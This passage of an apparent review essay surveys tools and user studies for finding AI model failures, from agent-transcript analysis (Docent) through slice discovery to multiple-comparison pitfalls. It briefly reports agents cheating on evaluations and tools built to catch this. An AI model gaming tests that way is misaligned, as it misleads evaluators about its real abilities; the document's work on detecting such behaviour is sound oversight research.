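An AI agent that uses tools over many steps can produce a transcript of hundreds of thousands of tokens (words and word pieces). *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, a post by the AI research lab Transluce, introduces Docent, a program for exploring such transcripts. According to Transluce's documentation, Docent can summarise, group and search transcripts, and help users form hypotheses about an agent.

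In one case, Docent revealed that an agent based on GPT-4o was trying to use software packages missing from its test environment. Adding them raised the share of tasks it solved on InterCode, a benchmark that includes cybersecurity tasks, from 68.6% to 78%. As with the pedestrians at the edge of the picture, the test caused part of the model's apparent weakness. Docent also revealed that GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task, a behaviour nobody would have listed in advance.

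Transluce gives another example in a text on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown. The coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Transluce concludes that the newer model is no less capable, but someone who needs an answer by a deadline might still count a time-out as a failure.

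To measure how common a behaviour is, the user first has to define it. Transluce explains that Docent turns a loose description such as "cheating" into detailed instructions that a language model can apply to every transcript, and that people can label some runs themselves. The definition is often the hard part, and the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* notes that people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear). Docent also separates database queries, which return the same result every time, from what Transluce calls "reading steps", in which a language model reads the text. An error in the count is therefore more likely to come from a reading step than from a query.

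Other programs give transcripts something like axes. *Transect* (2026) places an agent's activities and token use on a timeline that links back to the original text. *InconLens* (2026) lines up successful and failed runs of the same system so that the user can see where they diverge. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) draws each run of a software agent as a graph and lets users search large collections of them. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) labels each step with a type of behaviour and attaches the quotation that supports the label, so a reader can check any label without reading the whole transcript. It produced 2,289 labels for 32 runs, about 72 per run.

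Government testers use such methods too. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), discusses AI tools the centre built to find cases where agents cheated on its tests.

### Agents that operate the displays

If a language model can read transcripts and risk curves like those from the pneumonia data, it may also be able to do the exploring. In *WidgetVA*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets an AI agent filter, zoom and select data in linked charts, then check what changed before its next step. They tested it on 516 tasks with one chart and 608 with several. Some tasks specified what to find and how to look for it, while others left one or both open.

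The table compares answer scores, out of 100, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the three models tested, and for two people who did about a tenth of the tasks.

| What the task specified | One chart: agent | One chart: people | Several charts: agent | Several charts: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to find and how | 84.3 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| Only what to find | 80.7 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 91.7 |
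| Only how to look | 68.8 | 69.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |
| Neither | 56.6 | 66.5 | 35.3 | 33.9 |

Looking for an unknown unsafe region is most like the task in the last row, where the agent scored lowest. However, the scoring compares the agent's findings with a list that human annotators prepared, so a real discovery that the annotators overlooked would lower the score. This may also be why the people did so badly with several charts. GPT-5.6-Luna is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so current agents may do better.

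An agent can also use the interface correctly and still give the wrong answer. In one task, GPT-5.6-Luna filtered, sorted and compared the bars correctly, then answered "West" when the correct answer was "East". Depending on the model, between 4% and 17% of runs combined largely correct operations with a poor answer.

One of the paper's usage scenarios shows why somebody should check the agent's choices. A user asks it to find patterns of risk in a chart that plots computer services by delay and error rate. The agent first removes two outlying groups to zoom in on the crowded centre, but a safety analyst might care most about those outliers. The program records every step, so the user can return to the earlier view, and the agent later suggests examining the groups it removed.

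Chen and colleagues designed the system for tables of data and six types of chart, so it cannot explore a language model's outputs directly. Someone would first have to turn the outputs into a table, for example with one column for each concept in Policy Projector, and any errors in those labels would carry over into the agent's results.

The person also has to supply the goal and settle conflicts between goals. In another scenario, a photographer wants misty weather in Seattle without much rain. The agent finds that late September is mistier and early September is drier, and the photographer chooses early September. The Apple participants' rules contain a more serious conflict. One rule shows the recipient threatening messages with a warning, while another blocks cyber-bullying, which its writer defined as content that affects the user's mental health. A threatening message could match both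 rules. An agent could find and count all such messages, but someone has to decide whether the recipient should see them.

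## Whether exploration tools help people find more errors

The Apple participants always used the written list before Policy Projector, so extra time may explain some of the additional gaps they found. A controlled experiment can rule this out by giving people the same task and the same amount of time with an exploration tool and with a simpler one. Such experiments can measure how easy a tool is to use, how many errors people find, and whether they recognise an unsafe region. People may find a tool easier to use without finding more errors. They may also find forty errors without noticing that thirty of them belong to one unsafe region, or recognise the region after seeing only three errors.

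### Anchors around a circle

Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *AnchorViz*, describe a display for finding a classifier's errors in data that nobody has labelled. The display is a circle. The user drags an example, such as a restaurant's menu page, to the rim, where it becomes an anchor. The program compares the words on every other page with those on the anchor and pulls similar pages towards it. With several anchors, the position of a page is

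position = Σ (sₖ / S) × Vₖ

where sₖ is the page's similarity to anchor k, S is the sum of its similarities to all the anchors, and Vₖ is the anchor's place on the rim.

In the paper's example, a food blogger is building a classifier that finds recipe pages. Suppose the blogger puts a recipe anchor on the far left (−1) and a menu anchor on the far right (+1). A caterer's page has a similarity of 0.1 to the recipe and 0.4 to the menu, so its horizontal position is (−0.1 + 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.6, towards the right. Pages are coloured by the classifier's prediction, and this one is coloured "recipe" among pages coloured "not a recipe". The blogger opens it, sees that it advertises catering, labels it "not a recipe" and makes it a third anchor, which separates other catering pages from the rest.

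The position depends only on the ratio between the similarities, so a page with similarities of 0.01 and 0.04 would land in the same place, although it has almost nothing in common with either anchor.

### Errors the classifier is confident about

Uncertainty sampling is the usual automatic way to choose pages for a person to check. The classifier gives each page a score p from 0 to 1 and labels it a recipe if p is above 0.5. The program then lists the pages in order of |p − 0.5|, smallest first. A recipe with a score of 0.48 is near the top of the list, but one with a score of 0.05 is near the bottom, so a person who checks 50 pages out of several thousand won't see it.

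Classifiers often make confident errors because they lack a relevant input. Suppose a classifier starts from a total of −3 and adds a weight for each cooking word it knows, such as "oven" or "flour". A page of cocktail recipes contains none of these words, so its total stays at −3 and its score is 1 / (1 + e³) = 4.7%. A page about car insurance gets the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a relevant word is missing from the classifier's list.

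Chen and colleagues call these feature blindness errors. They test for one by adding the misclassified page to the training data with its correct label and retraining. If the classifier still gets the page wrong, it probably needs a new feature and not just another label. A person who knows that cocktails have recipes can recognise the error whatever score the classifier gives the page.

### Forty-one errors in twenty minutes

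The team tested the display with 16 employees of a large software company, including nine data scientists, three software engineers and a financial manager. Twelve built machine learning models at work or had a doctorate in a related field. The classifier identified web pages about cooking, so the task required only everyday knowledge of the subject. The researchers had deliberately weakened the classifier by removing 25 of its 37 features and most of the words in the others. It classified all its training pages correctly, but only 75.8% of test pages. Each participant had 20 minutes to find a varied set of mistakes among about 3,700 unlabelled pages.

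Participants found 40.9 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 19.6. The researchers compared their results with the first 50 or so pages that automatic samplers would have chosen. The classifier was wrong on 47.8% of the uncertainty sampler's pages, but only 8.7% were feature blindness errors. Such errors made up 24.0% of the whole set, so random picking would have found them more often. The pages found by 15 of the 16 participants had higher shares of both errors overall and feature blindness errors than any automatic sampler's pages.

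This comparison favours the participants. They were asked to label pages the classifier had misclassified and could read a page before deciding whether to label it, whereas nobody screened the samplers' choices. A fairer test would give people 20 minutes to work through a sampler's list. Chen and colleagues had planned a controlled experiment with an uncertainty sampler, but dropped it after four pilot sessions because people needed a long time to learn the tool and the task.

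We can roughly estimate what that experiment might have found. The classifier was wrong on 25.5% of all pages, so a person opening pages at random would need about 160 to find 41 errors, or one page every 7.5 seconds. A person using the uncertainty sampler's list would need about 86, or one every 14 seconds. A quick reader might manage that, but would find few feature blindness errors. The evidence that the display helps is therefore stronger for confident errors than for the total number of errors.

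It is also unclear how much the anchors contributed. The pages a user would notice are those whose predicted label is the opposite of the nearby anchors' label. For 12 of the 16 participants, these pages were more likely than a random page to be errors, but they included only about 13% of all errors. The researchers also retrained the classifier on the pages each participant had found. All 16 retrained classifiers beat the one trained on the uncertainty sampler's choices, but only three beat those trained on random samples.

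Some participants generalized from single errors to a region where the classifier might fail. One found a misclassified page that was a list of recipes, suspected that the classifier did badly on such lists, and made an anchor to look for others. This participant also said the classifier was weak on long instructional pages. But the study did not count such discoveries or measure the error rate in these groups, so its results are about individual errors.

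### A second study with a human baseline

Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019), in a longer article also titled *AnchorViz*, compared people using the display with people using uncertainty sampling. Fourteen employees, all with some machine learning knowledge, built classifiers for online discussions about cars and gun politics. Each participant had 20 minutes with a version of the display that used lists of words as anchors and 20 minutes with an uncertainty sampler and keyword search, working on a different topic each time. The researchers varied the order.

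| | Labels given | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, sampler and search | 36.3 | 79% |
| Cars, AnchorViz | 25.3 | 79% |
| Guns, sampler and search | 48.3 | 68% |
| Guns, AnchorViz | 27.0 | 69% |

Suh and colleagues emphasise that people needed fewer labels with AnchorViz to reach a similar accuracy. Both sessions lasted 20 minutes, and on the cars topic, classifiers built with AnchorViz reached a higher accuracy earlier, on average. They did not test the performance differences for significance, because the sample was small and the two interfaces differed in several ways. They also did not count the errors people found.

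Eight of the 14 participants preferred AnchorViz, two preferred the sampler and four had no preference. Survey ratings did not differ significantly, and participants rated it slightly easier to find good examples with the sampler. How productive participants felt also did not reliably match their results. One complained of labelling only about ten more examples with AnchorViz, but had built the most accurate cars classifier (88.5%).

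### What-if scenarios for sequences

Some models make a series of decisions, and an error may depend on how one step leads to the next. *VIME* (Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) presents a program for exploring such models. Its main view is a Sankey diagram, in which each column shows one feature at one moment and wider bands between columns mean that more sequences follow that path. The user creates a what-if scenario by choosing features, filtering their values, grouping similar values and zooming in on part of the sequence. One tab shows the training data and another shows sequences generated by the model, with the same filters applied to both.

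The researchers trained one of their models on 23,988 recordings of 26 drivers passing through intersections. It predicts whether a driver has past traffic violations, which they treat as a sign of aggressive driving, and it can also generate new drives. In the paper's walk-through, a fictional engineer selects cars that go straight on at traffic signals and stop before leaving the intersection. In some of the model's generated sequences, cars slow from over 50 miles per hour to a standstill within two seconds. That requires decelerating at about 11 metres per second squared, more than ordinary cars can manage. The data tab contains only 15 sequences for this scenario, and the program displays a warning that this is too few.

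The other model forecasts how well people with multiple sclerosis will function at the end of the day. It predicts that some people who wake up very tired will have high leg function by bedtime. The data again contain only 15 records of people who wake up this tired, and none shows this recovery. But Das Antar and colleagues consider the model right in this case, because some people with the disease can stay active despite feeling tired. The display shows the same warning sign in both cases, so users need to know about cars or the disease to tell the error from the sound prediction.

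### Fourteen machine learning experts

The study's 14 participants were graduate students in computer science and related fields, with experience building or using machine learning models. Eight examined the multiple sclerosis model and six examined the driving model. None had specialist knowledge of either subject. The baseline was Google's What-If Tool, which the researchers had extended to show predictions for each step and how much each input contributed to them.

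Participants first recreated an assigned scenario with both tools, in varying order. They then chose one tool to explore scenarios of their own. The researchers recorded what participants said as they worked and sorted the comments into categories. They did not count errors or collect usability ratings, so the study has no effect sizes.

Twelve of the 14 participants chose VIME for the second task, and one of the other two switched to it partway through. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Participants found it easier to build scenarios about groups of sequences with VIME, because the baseline's main chart could relate only two features at once. The baseline was better for examining a single sequence, which in VIME required adding filters until only one sequence was left. The researchers saw no notable difference in completion times,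 but each task had a fixed time limit.

These results are good evidence that the participants preferred VIME, but weak evidence that it helps people find more errors. In the first task, everyone examined the same scenario and found similar problems. In the second, each participant used mainly one tool, so there was no comparison between tools. A what-if scenario can be an unsafe region, but the researchers supplied the region in the first task and did not count the regions people found in the second.

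Participants' lack of domain knowledge also limited what they could conclude. Participants who drove could suggest plausible scenarios, such as speeding up to beat a changing light. One noticed that the model had no input for the colour of the light, which could determine whether stopping was aggressive. But participants often assumed the training data was correct. One participant said that a clinician should check the findings about multiple sclerosis.

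### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) counted what people found with a program for checking the explanations that a model gives for its answers about pictures. The program links a map of the examples to charts of three automatic quality scores. The 16 participants, mostly doctoral students with machine learning experience, looked for poor explanations and doubtful scores. They had ten minutes with the program and ten with a table that they could sort but not filter.

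| Average per participant | Table | ExCritique | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible problems found | 1.69 | 2.44 | 0.04 |
| Examples opened | 5.56 | 6.25 | 0.31 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 72.5 | 69.7 | not given |
| Workload score (out of 100) | 27.8 | 27.0 | not given |

The gain in problems found is moderate (an effect size of 0.56) and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.47. Nobody independently checked whether the problems were real. Participants especially valued filtering by several scores at once, which an ordinary spreadsheet also allows, so the linked charts may not account for all of the gain. The program did not score higher for usability, so a tool may help people find more problems without being easier to use.

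The other recent results are mixed. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that people checking an AI agent's work detected 2.12 issues per session with an interactive tool and 1.75 with a baseline, but their success rates were almost the same. *Vipera* (2025) had 20 students and four expert auditors test a program for auditing image generators. With the full program, they tried more criteria and rated their own performance higher, but saved 0.8 findings per prompt, compared with 1.2 with the simplest version. Everyone used the simplest version first and the full program last, so they may have found the obvious problems before they reached the full program.

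### Finding groups of failures

The clearest evidence about regions comes from *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), which asked 40 people to find topics on which an image model often failed. They had two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes each and moved to a new topic after finding eight to ten failures in one. In only one round, the program used the failures found so far to guide the search for further images and topics. With this guidance, people found nearly twice as many failures, and 12 of the 40 found at least two failure-prone topics, compared with one of 40 without it.

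This result supports guided search more than visual display, since the two rounds differed in the guidance. Even with guidance, 28 of the 40 found fewer than two topics, which shows how hard the task is. A topic with eight failures is much more like an unsafe region than a single error is, although its description may still be wrong about where the failures begin and end.

Simple guidance can help people find errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), people tested a language model for two hours. Those given a list of abilities to test and templates for writing examples found more severe problems than those who worked unaided.

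### Do domain experts find more?

None of these experiments compares domain experts with other users of the same tool, and no published study appears to have compared the two groups at finding a model's errors. The kidney and obstetrics study of AICare found that senior clinicians inspected the risk curve more often than juniors, but it did not measure who found more of the model's errors. *Vipera* had only four expert auditors, too few for a reliable comparison, and their expertise was in auditing AI.

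In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried to provoke bad answers to medical questions. Reviewers with medical training judged 20.1% of 1,504 responses inappropriate. This rate pools all the participants' prompts, so it does not show whether the clinicians' prompts drew inappropriate responses more often than the others'.

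In the AnchorViz study, machine learning expertise may have helped. All the participants knew enough about cooking for the task, but the three whose pages improved the classifier more than random samples did were all among the eight with the most machine learning experience. That would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

Researchers could test the value of domain expertise directly by using models with planted flaws, like Liu and Yang's clinical models. Doctors and data scientists would search the same models for the same length of time, half of each profession with an interactive display and half with a spreadsheet. The researchers would count how many planted regions each of the four groups found and how many of the regions they reported did not exist.

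## Whether the regions people describe are real

Someone who has collected eight similar failures still has to describe what they have in common, and other people will act on that description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) give the example of a company that hears its detector misses stop signs in snow. The company might send cars out to collect snowy pictures, or delay its launch in snowy places. If the detector works as well in snow as in other weather, that effort is wasted, and retraining may make the model worse elsewhere. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran an experiment to test how often such descriptions are true.

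### Grouping errors automatically

Participants looked at photographs selected by slice discovery algorithms. These algorithms search a dataset, without needing metadata, for sets of similar examples on which the model often fails. Researchers call each set a slice, but it may contain only some of the examples in a region, so "group" is a less misleading word.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start from an embedding that places pictures and texts in the same space, such as CLIP's. Their program assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden groups, and looks for the groups that maximise

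Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. If γ were zero, the program would group pictures by appearance alone. A higher γ gives more weight to grouping pictures with the same kind of error. Johnson and colleagues set γ to 10.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which groups pictures that the tested model represents similarly, whereas Domino groups pictures that CLIP represents similarly. PlaneSpot compresses the tested model's embedding of each picture to two coordinates, adds the model's confidence as a third and looks for clusters. It ranks groups by error rate times number of errors, which favours large groups, while Domino ranks them by how far the predictions depart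 from the labels.

Both programs had done fairly well at finding weaknesses that researchers had planted. Domino found 36% of 1,235 such weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In Plumb's tests on simple synthetic images, PlaneSpot found 88% and Domino 64%. On real photographs, these figures fell to 48% and 38%, even with a looser definition of success. But nobody in these tests had to look at a group and say what it meant, and Plumb and colleagues proposed a user study to test this.

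### Fifteen students and sixty groups

The model in Johnson's study detected objects in everyday photographs, and the team chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline each produced four groups of photographs, 60 groups in all. The baseline drew its groups at random from photographs in which the model had missed the object.

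Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each saw 12 groups of photographs, without knowing which method had produced them. Each group appeared as a grid of 20 photographs with the model's misses outlined in red. For each group, the student described one kind of photograph on which the model did worse, marked the pictures that fitted the description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. These descriptions gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

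To test a hypothesis, the researchers again used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually matched it. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

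They found the required 15 matches for only 136 hypotheses and dropped the other 44. This excluded more than a quarter of the hypotheses from the two algorithms but only about 15% of those from the baseline. Descriptions of rare situations are the hardest to test this way, and some of the dropped hypotheses may have been true.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
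| Displayed photographs that fitted the description (of 20) | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino differed significantly from the baseline of random errors (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.38), although students found its groups as easy to describe as Domino's and much easier than random errors. Even random errors led to a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, probably because a weak region contributes more than its share of errors. The tests assume the hypotheses are independent, but the hypotheses came from 15 people and 60 groups, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

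The percentages also depend heavily on the comparison sample. The model found broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs but in 88% of the comparison sample, probably because CLIP tends to pick photographs that show the object in plain view. If the model is right on 65% of the photographs that match a hypothesis about broccoli, the hypothesis counts as correct because that is 23 points below the comparison sample, even though it is 7 points above the rate for all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues chose this comparison because CLIP probably picks easy photographs for the hypotheses too. When they used all photographs of the object instead, the shares of correct hypotheses fell to 20%, 41% and 53%. A different way of retrieving the matching photographs raised them to 48%, 67% and 89%. The three conditions stayed in the same order each time, so the finding that Domino helps is more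 reliable than the figure of 73%.

The matching photographs came from the same dataset that the algorithms had searched, and the paper does not mention removing the ones people had already been shown. Some of the errors that led people to a hypothesis may therefore also have helped to confirm it.

### How a harmless region comes to look weak

In this study, hypotheses whose descriptions fitted more of the 20 photographs were not significantly more likely to be correct. For the two algorithms, the correlation between the number of fitting photographs and correctness was 0.06 (p = 0.60). When at least 15 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. With about 85 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

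The likely reason is that the algorithms search for errors, which Plumb and colleagues had warned about. Groups found this way have the same fault as a line drawn around the red patch on an embedding map.

Even a group that includes some of the model's successes can mislead. Suppose a detector produces these results on 1,000 photographs of giraffes:

| | Photographs | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
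| With people | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Without people | 800 | 130 | 16.25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

A model misses the giraffe in 20 of 200 photographs of giraffes with people. A slice discovery algorithm returns a group of 20 of these photographs, containing 16 of the misses and four of the successes. A viewer sees that the model missed 80% of the giraffes in the group, compared with 15% overall, and describes the group as "giraffes with people". The description fits every photograph in the group, but the model misses only 10% of all giraffes with people, so it does better on them than on other giraffes.

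The size of the distortion follows from how the program selects:

odds of error on display = odds of error in the region × (share of errors selected / share of successes selected)

Here the viewer sees 20/180 × (0.8 / 0.0222) = 1/9 × 36 = 4 misses for every success, but cannot know the factor of 36. With the same selection, a region with a true miss rate of 2.7% would appear to have a miss rate of 50%.

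A group of photographs defined partly by the model's errors, such as missed stop signs, is not an operating region, because a driver cannot tell whether the next photograph will belong to it. Snow could define a region because a driver can see that it is snowing.

### When viewers disagree

All three viewers wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 groups, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. The study counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so, and a stricter rule would have produced even less agreement.

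Small differences in wording can change which photographs a region contains, and therefore the model's error rate on it. Johnson and colleagues told the annotators that "a photo of children eating broccoli" is different from "photos of broccoli and small children", since a child may be sitting beside the broccoli without eating it.

When viewers describe a group differently, more than one of them may be right. Plumb and colleagues found that slice discovery algorithms often merge several planted weaknesses into a single group, so two viewers could each describe a real one. In a pilot for Johnson's study, participants sometimes joined two ideas, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The researchers then asked for one concept per group, which must have hidden some of these cases. A team could instead collect everyone's descriptions and test them all. With only one viewer,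 the team would not learn that the group had other plausible descriptions.

### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment, which Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and they could propose other triples to learn whether those fitted too. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12 is told "yes" and learns little. Trying 1-2-3 would also get a "yes", but that answer would refute the suspected rule. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. They had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their own hypothesis for every one that fitted it,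 compared with 0.24 for the others.

A person who suspects that the detector misses giraffes when they appear with people, and then opens more missed giraffes with people, is like someone trying 8-10-12. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools encourage this search for confirmation by retrieving the examples most similar to those that support the hypothesis. They propose that tools instead retrieve counter-evidence, such as giraffes that the detector did find with people, but they did not test this. One of their participants asked for more photographs to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

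Counter-evidence is also a selected sample. In the example above, a tool could show 180 successes with people, but it could also fill a screen with successes if the miss rate were 50%. A random sample from the described region, with successes and failures in their true proportions, avoids both distortions. Looking inside the region is not itself a sign of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues mention later work showing that testing cases that fit a hypothesis can still refute it. Here, the hypothesis is refuted if the model is right on most of the sample.

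Prompting people to consider the opposite might also help, but the recent evidence comes from language models. Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven of them a version of Wason's task. Two prompts adapted from research on people raised the average share of rules found from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six models that reason before answering. For the other five, one prompt raised the average from 19% to 25% and the other lowered it to 13%. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a hypothesis before they searched for information. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, and instructions that led models to open more counter-evidence did not necessarily make their answers more accurate. If people are similar, showing viewers the contrary photographs may not be enough to change their minds.

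### Students and domain experts

The photographs in Johnson's study show objects that a four-year-old could recognise, so the students knew enough about the subject. They had to describe every group, even one that looked like a jumble, whereas an analyst could decide that such a group had no pattern. They also could not filter or search the data, or open more photographs. The study therefore measures how well people interpret a fixed display, and people who can check their ideas as they go may do better.

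In a specialist field, knowledge of the subject matters more. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly by spotting the chest drain that doctors use to treat them. As a result, the models often make errors on patients without a drain. A radiologist looking at a group of such errors might notice that the drains are missing and realise that the patients may not have been treated yet, while a computer science student might miss this. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians might interpret the groups differently.

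Domain experts are probably better than students at naming a region and judging the harm, but just as likely to be misled by which examples they are shown. A radiologist who sees only a model's errors cannot tell how many X-rays without drains it read correctly. Experts may also find it easier to explain a pattern that isn't real, as the physicians who edited the German intensive care model sometimes did. In Yan and colleagues' study, three people who develop driving systems all recognised that one group of a car detector's errors came from airports. They also suggested causes beyond the program's explanation, and one thought some of the labels were wrong. Three people are too few to show that experts agree more than students do.

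### Methods from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication of Johnson's experiment appears to have been published, but some newer programs deal with the selection problem. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) first uses a multimodal model to tag every image, with tags for the object, the background and the picture as a whole. It then calculates accuracy for each combination of tags, so successes count as well as failures. But it keeps combinations with as few as ten images. A model that is wrong 20% of the time everywhere will still make four or more errors on about 12% of sets of ten, so a search through hundreds of them needs a correction for the number tested.

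*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also automates the hypotheses. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model scores how well each object fits, from 0 to 1. The program tests each hypothesis on both correct and incorrect detections, and keeps it if errors become more common as the fit improves. But its main test uses the steepest slope from many small windows of data, and a slope can be steep by chance. An alternative version requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation.

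The program scored 0.73 on a benchmark of regions that three computer vision researchers defined, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The score is the share of a group's ten most typical examples that belong to a known weak region. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's predictions outside these regions with correct answers, so the benchmark contains none of the scattered errors that could mislead a program on real data.

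Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, still group only the misclassified images, which they consider an advantage because it isolates the failures. Their method applies to models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then classify from those. It changes one predicted concept at a time to see which concepts keep a group's images together. On the pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, it scored 0.83 on the same measure, compared with 0.62 for Domino.

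This model correctly classified about 80% of land birds over water, which researchers usually treat as a weak region of such models. In one group of errors, it wrongly predicted that land birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. "Land birds over water" would therefore have been too broad a description of that failure, but a person who saw only the errors could not have known this.

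## Confirming a region and acting on it

To establish that a suspicious pattern is an unsafe region, a team has to define the region without using the model's errors, confirm on held-out data that the model does worse there, and show that the expected harm exceeds what is acceptable for the application.

A high error rate does not always settle this last point. In the weld example, the model got 60 of 200 rainy photographs wrong. If those photographs were a fresh random sample, the true error rate would probably lie between 24% and 37% (a 95% confidence interval). A company that tolerates a 10% error rate could then call rain unsafe, but one that tolerates 30% would need more photographs to decide.

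### False discoveries in random data

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people are wrong about what they find in interactive displays. They recruited 28 university students who had used data analysis tools and taken at least an introductory statistics course. Each student explored a table of 300 or 1,000 rows about either the customers of a shopping website or people's sleep. The students had up to 15 minutes to plot, filter and brush the data and write down any observations they considered reliable.

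The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which observations were true. They grouped the columns into random pairs, made the two columns in each pair correlated and left everything else unrelated. The students reported 155 observations, and on average over 60% of each student's observations were wrong. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018), a thesis that describes the experiment in detail, also separates claims that a pattern existed from claims that there was none. On average, 74% of each student's claims of a pattern were false. Claims that there was no pattern were nearly always right.

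These rates depend heavily on the data. The shopping table had 12 columns, which make 66 possible pairs, and only six of those pairs were related. Someone who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong 91% of the time. Zgraggen warns that the rate may vary greatly with other people, tools and datasets. The related pairs were also chosen at random, so knowing about shopping or sleep could not help, whereas a domain expert looking at a real model can reject some implausible patterns.

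The team then converted each observation into a statistical test. When they ran the tests on the data the students had explored, 11% of the confirmed patterns were false, about twice the 5% target. On newly generated data, about 5% were false.

The excess came from uncounted comparisons. The researchers reviewed video and eye-tracking recordings with the students and identified another 620 comparisons, about 22 per student, that had led to no report. For example, a student might have compared the ages of two groups, seen no difference and moved on. When the researchers included these 620 comparisons in the statistical correction, the share of false patterns fell to about 5%, even on the original data. An expert who looks at thirty plots of a model's errors and reports the worst one has the same problem, and rarely has a recording that would show the other comparisons.

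Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, quote the statistician Tukey, who called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and insights*, found that some ways of displaying uncertainty led people to make fewer false discoveries than with no correction, but a formal correction still did better.

### Testing 200 harmless regions

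Suppose a team tests 200 regions, and the model does no worse in any of them than elsewhere. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the team should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms.

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Suppose the team also tests five regions that really are weak and detects four of them. Its list will contain about 14 regions, of which about ten will be harmless.

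The team can remove most of the false alarms from this list by testing the 14 regions again on held-out examples, which played no part in the search. It should then expect only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false alarms among the 10 harmless regions. Holding out examples leaves fewer to explore. If the team sets aside half of 200 rainy photographs, it has 100 for finding the problem and 100 for confirming it. The held-out half gives a valid test only once, so if the team changes its description of the region after seeing the result, it needs new data to test the new description.

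A team without spare data can make each test stricter with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 regions, each has to pass at 0.025%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes moderate weaknesses harder to detect. The weld model is wrong on 3% of photographs, so it should make about six errors on 200 photographs. A region with 12 errors would pass a single test, because chance alone would produce 12 or more only about 2% of the time. With the correction, the region would need at least 17 errors. The rain slice has 60 errors and would still pass easily.

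The Bonferroni correction also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which someone exploring data does not. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) addresses this in Slice Finder, a program that searches a table for groups on which a model does worse. Slice Finder describes each group by conditions, such as "country is Germany and sex is male". It tries single conditions first, then adds conditions only to groups it has not already reported.

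To be reported, a group has to pass a significance test and have a large enough effect size:

φ = √2 × (average loss in the group − average loss elsewhere) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

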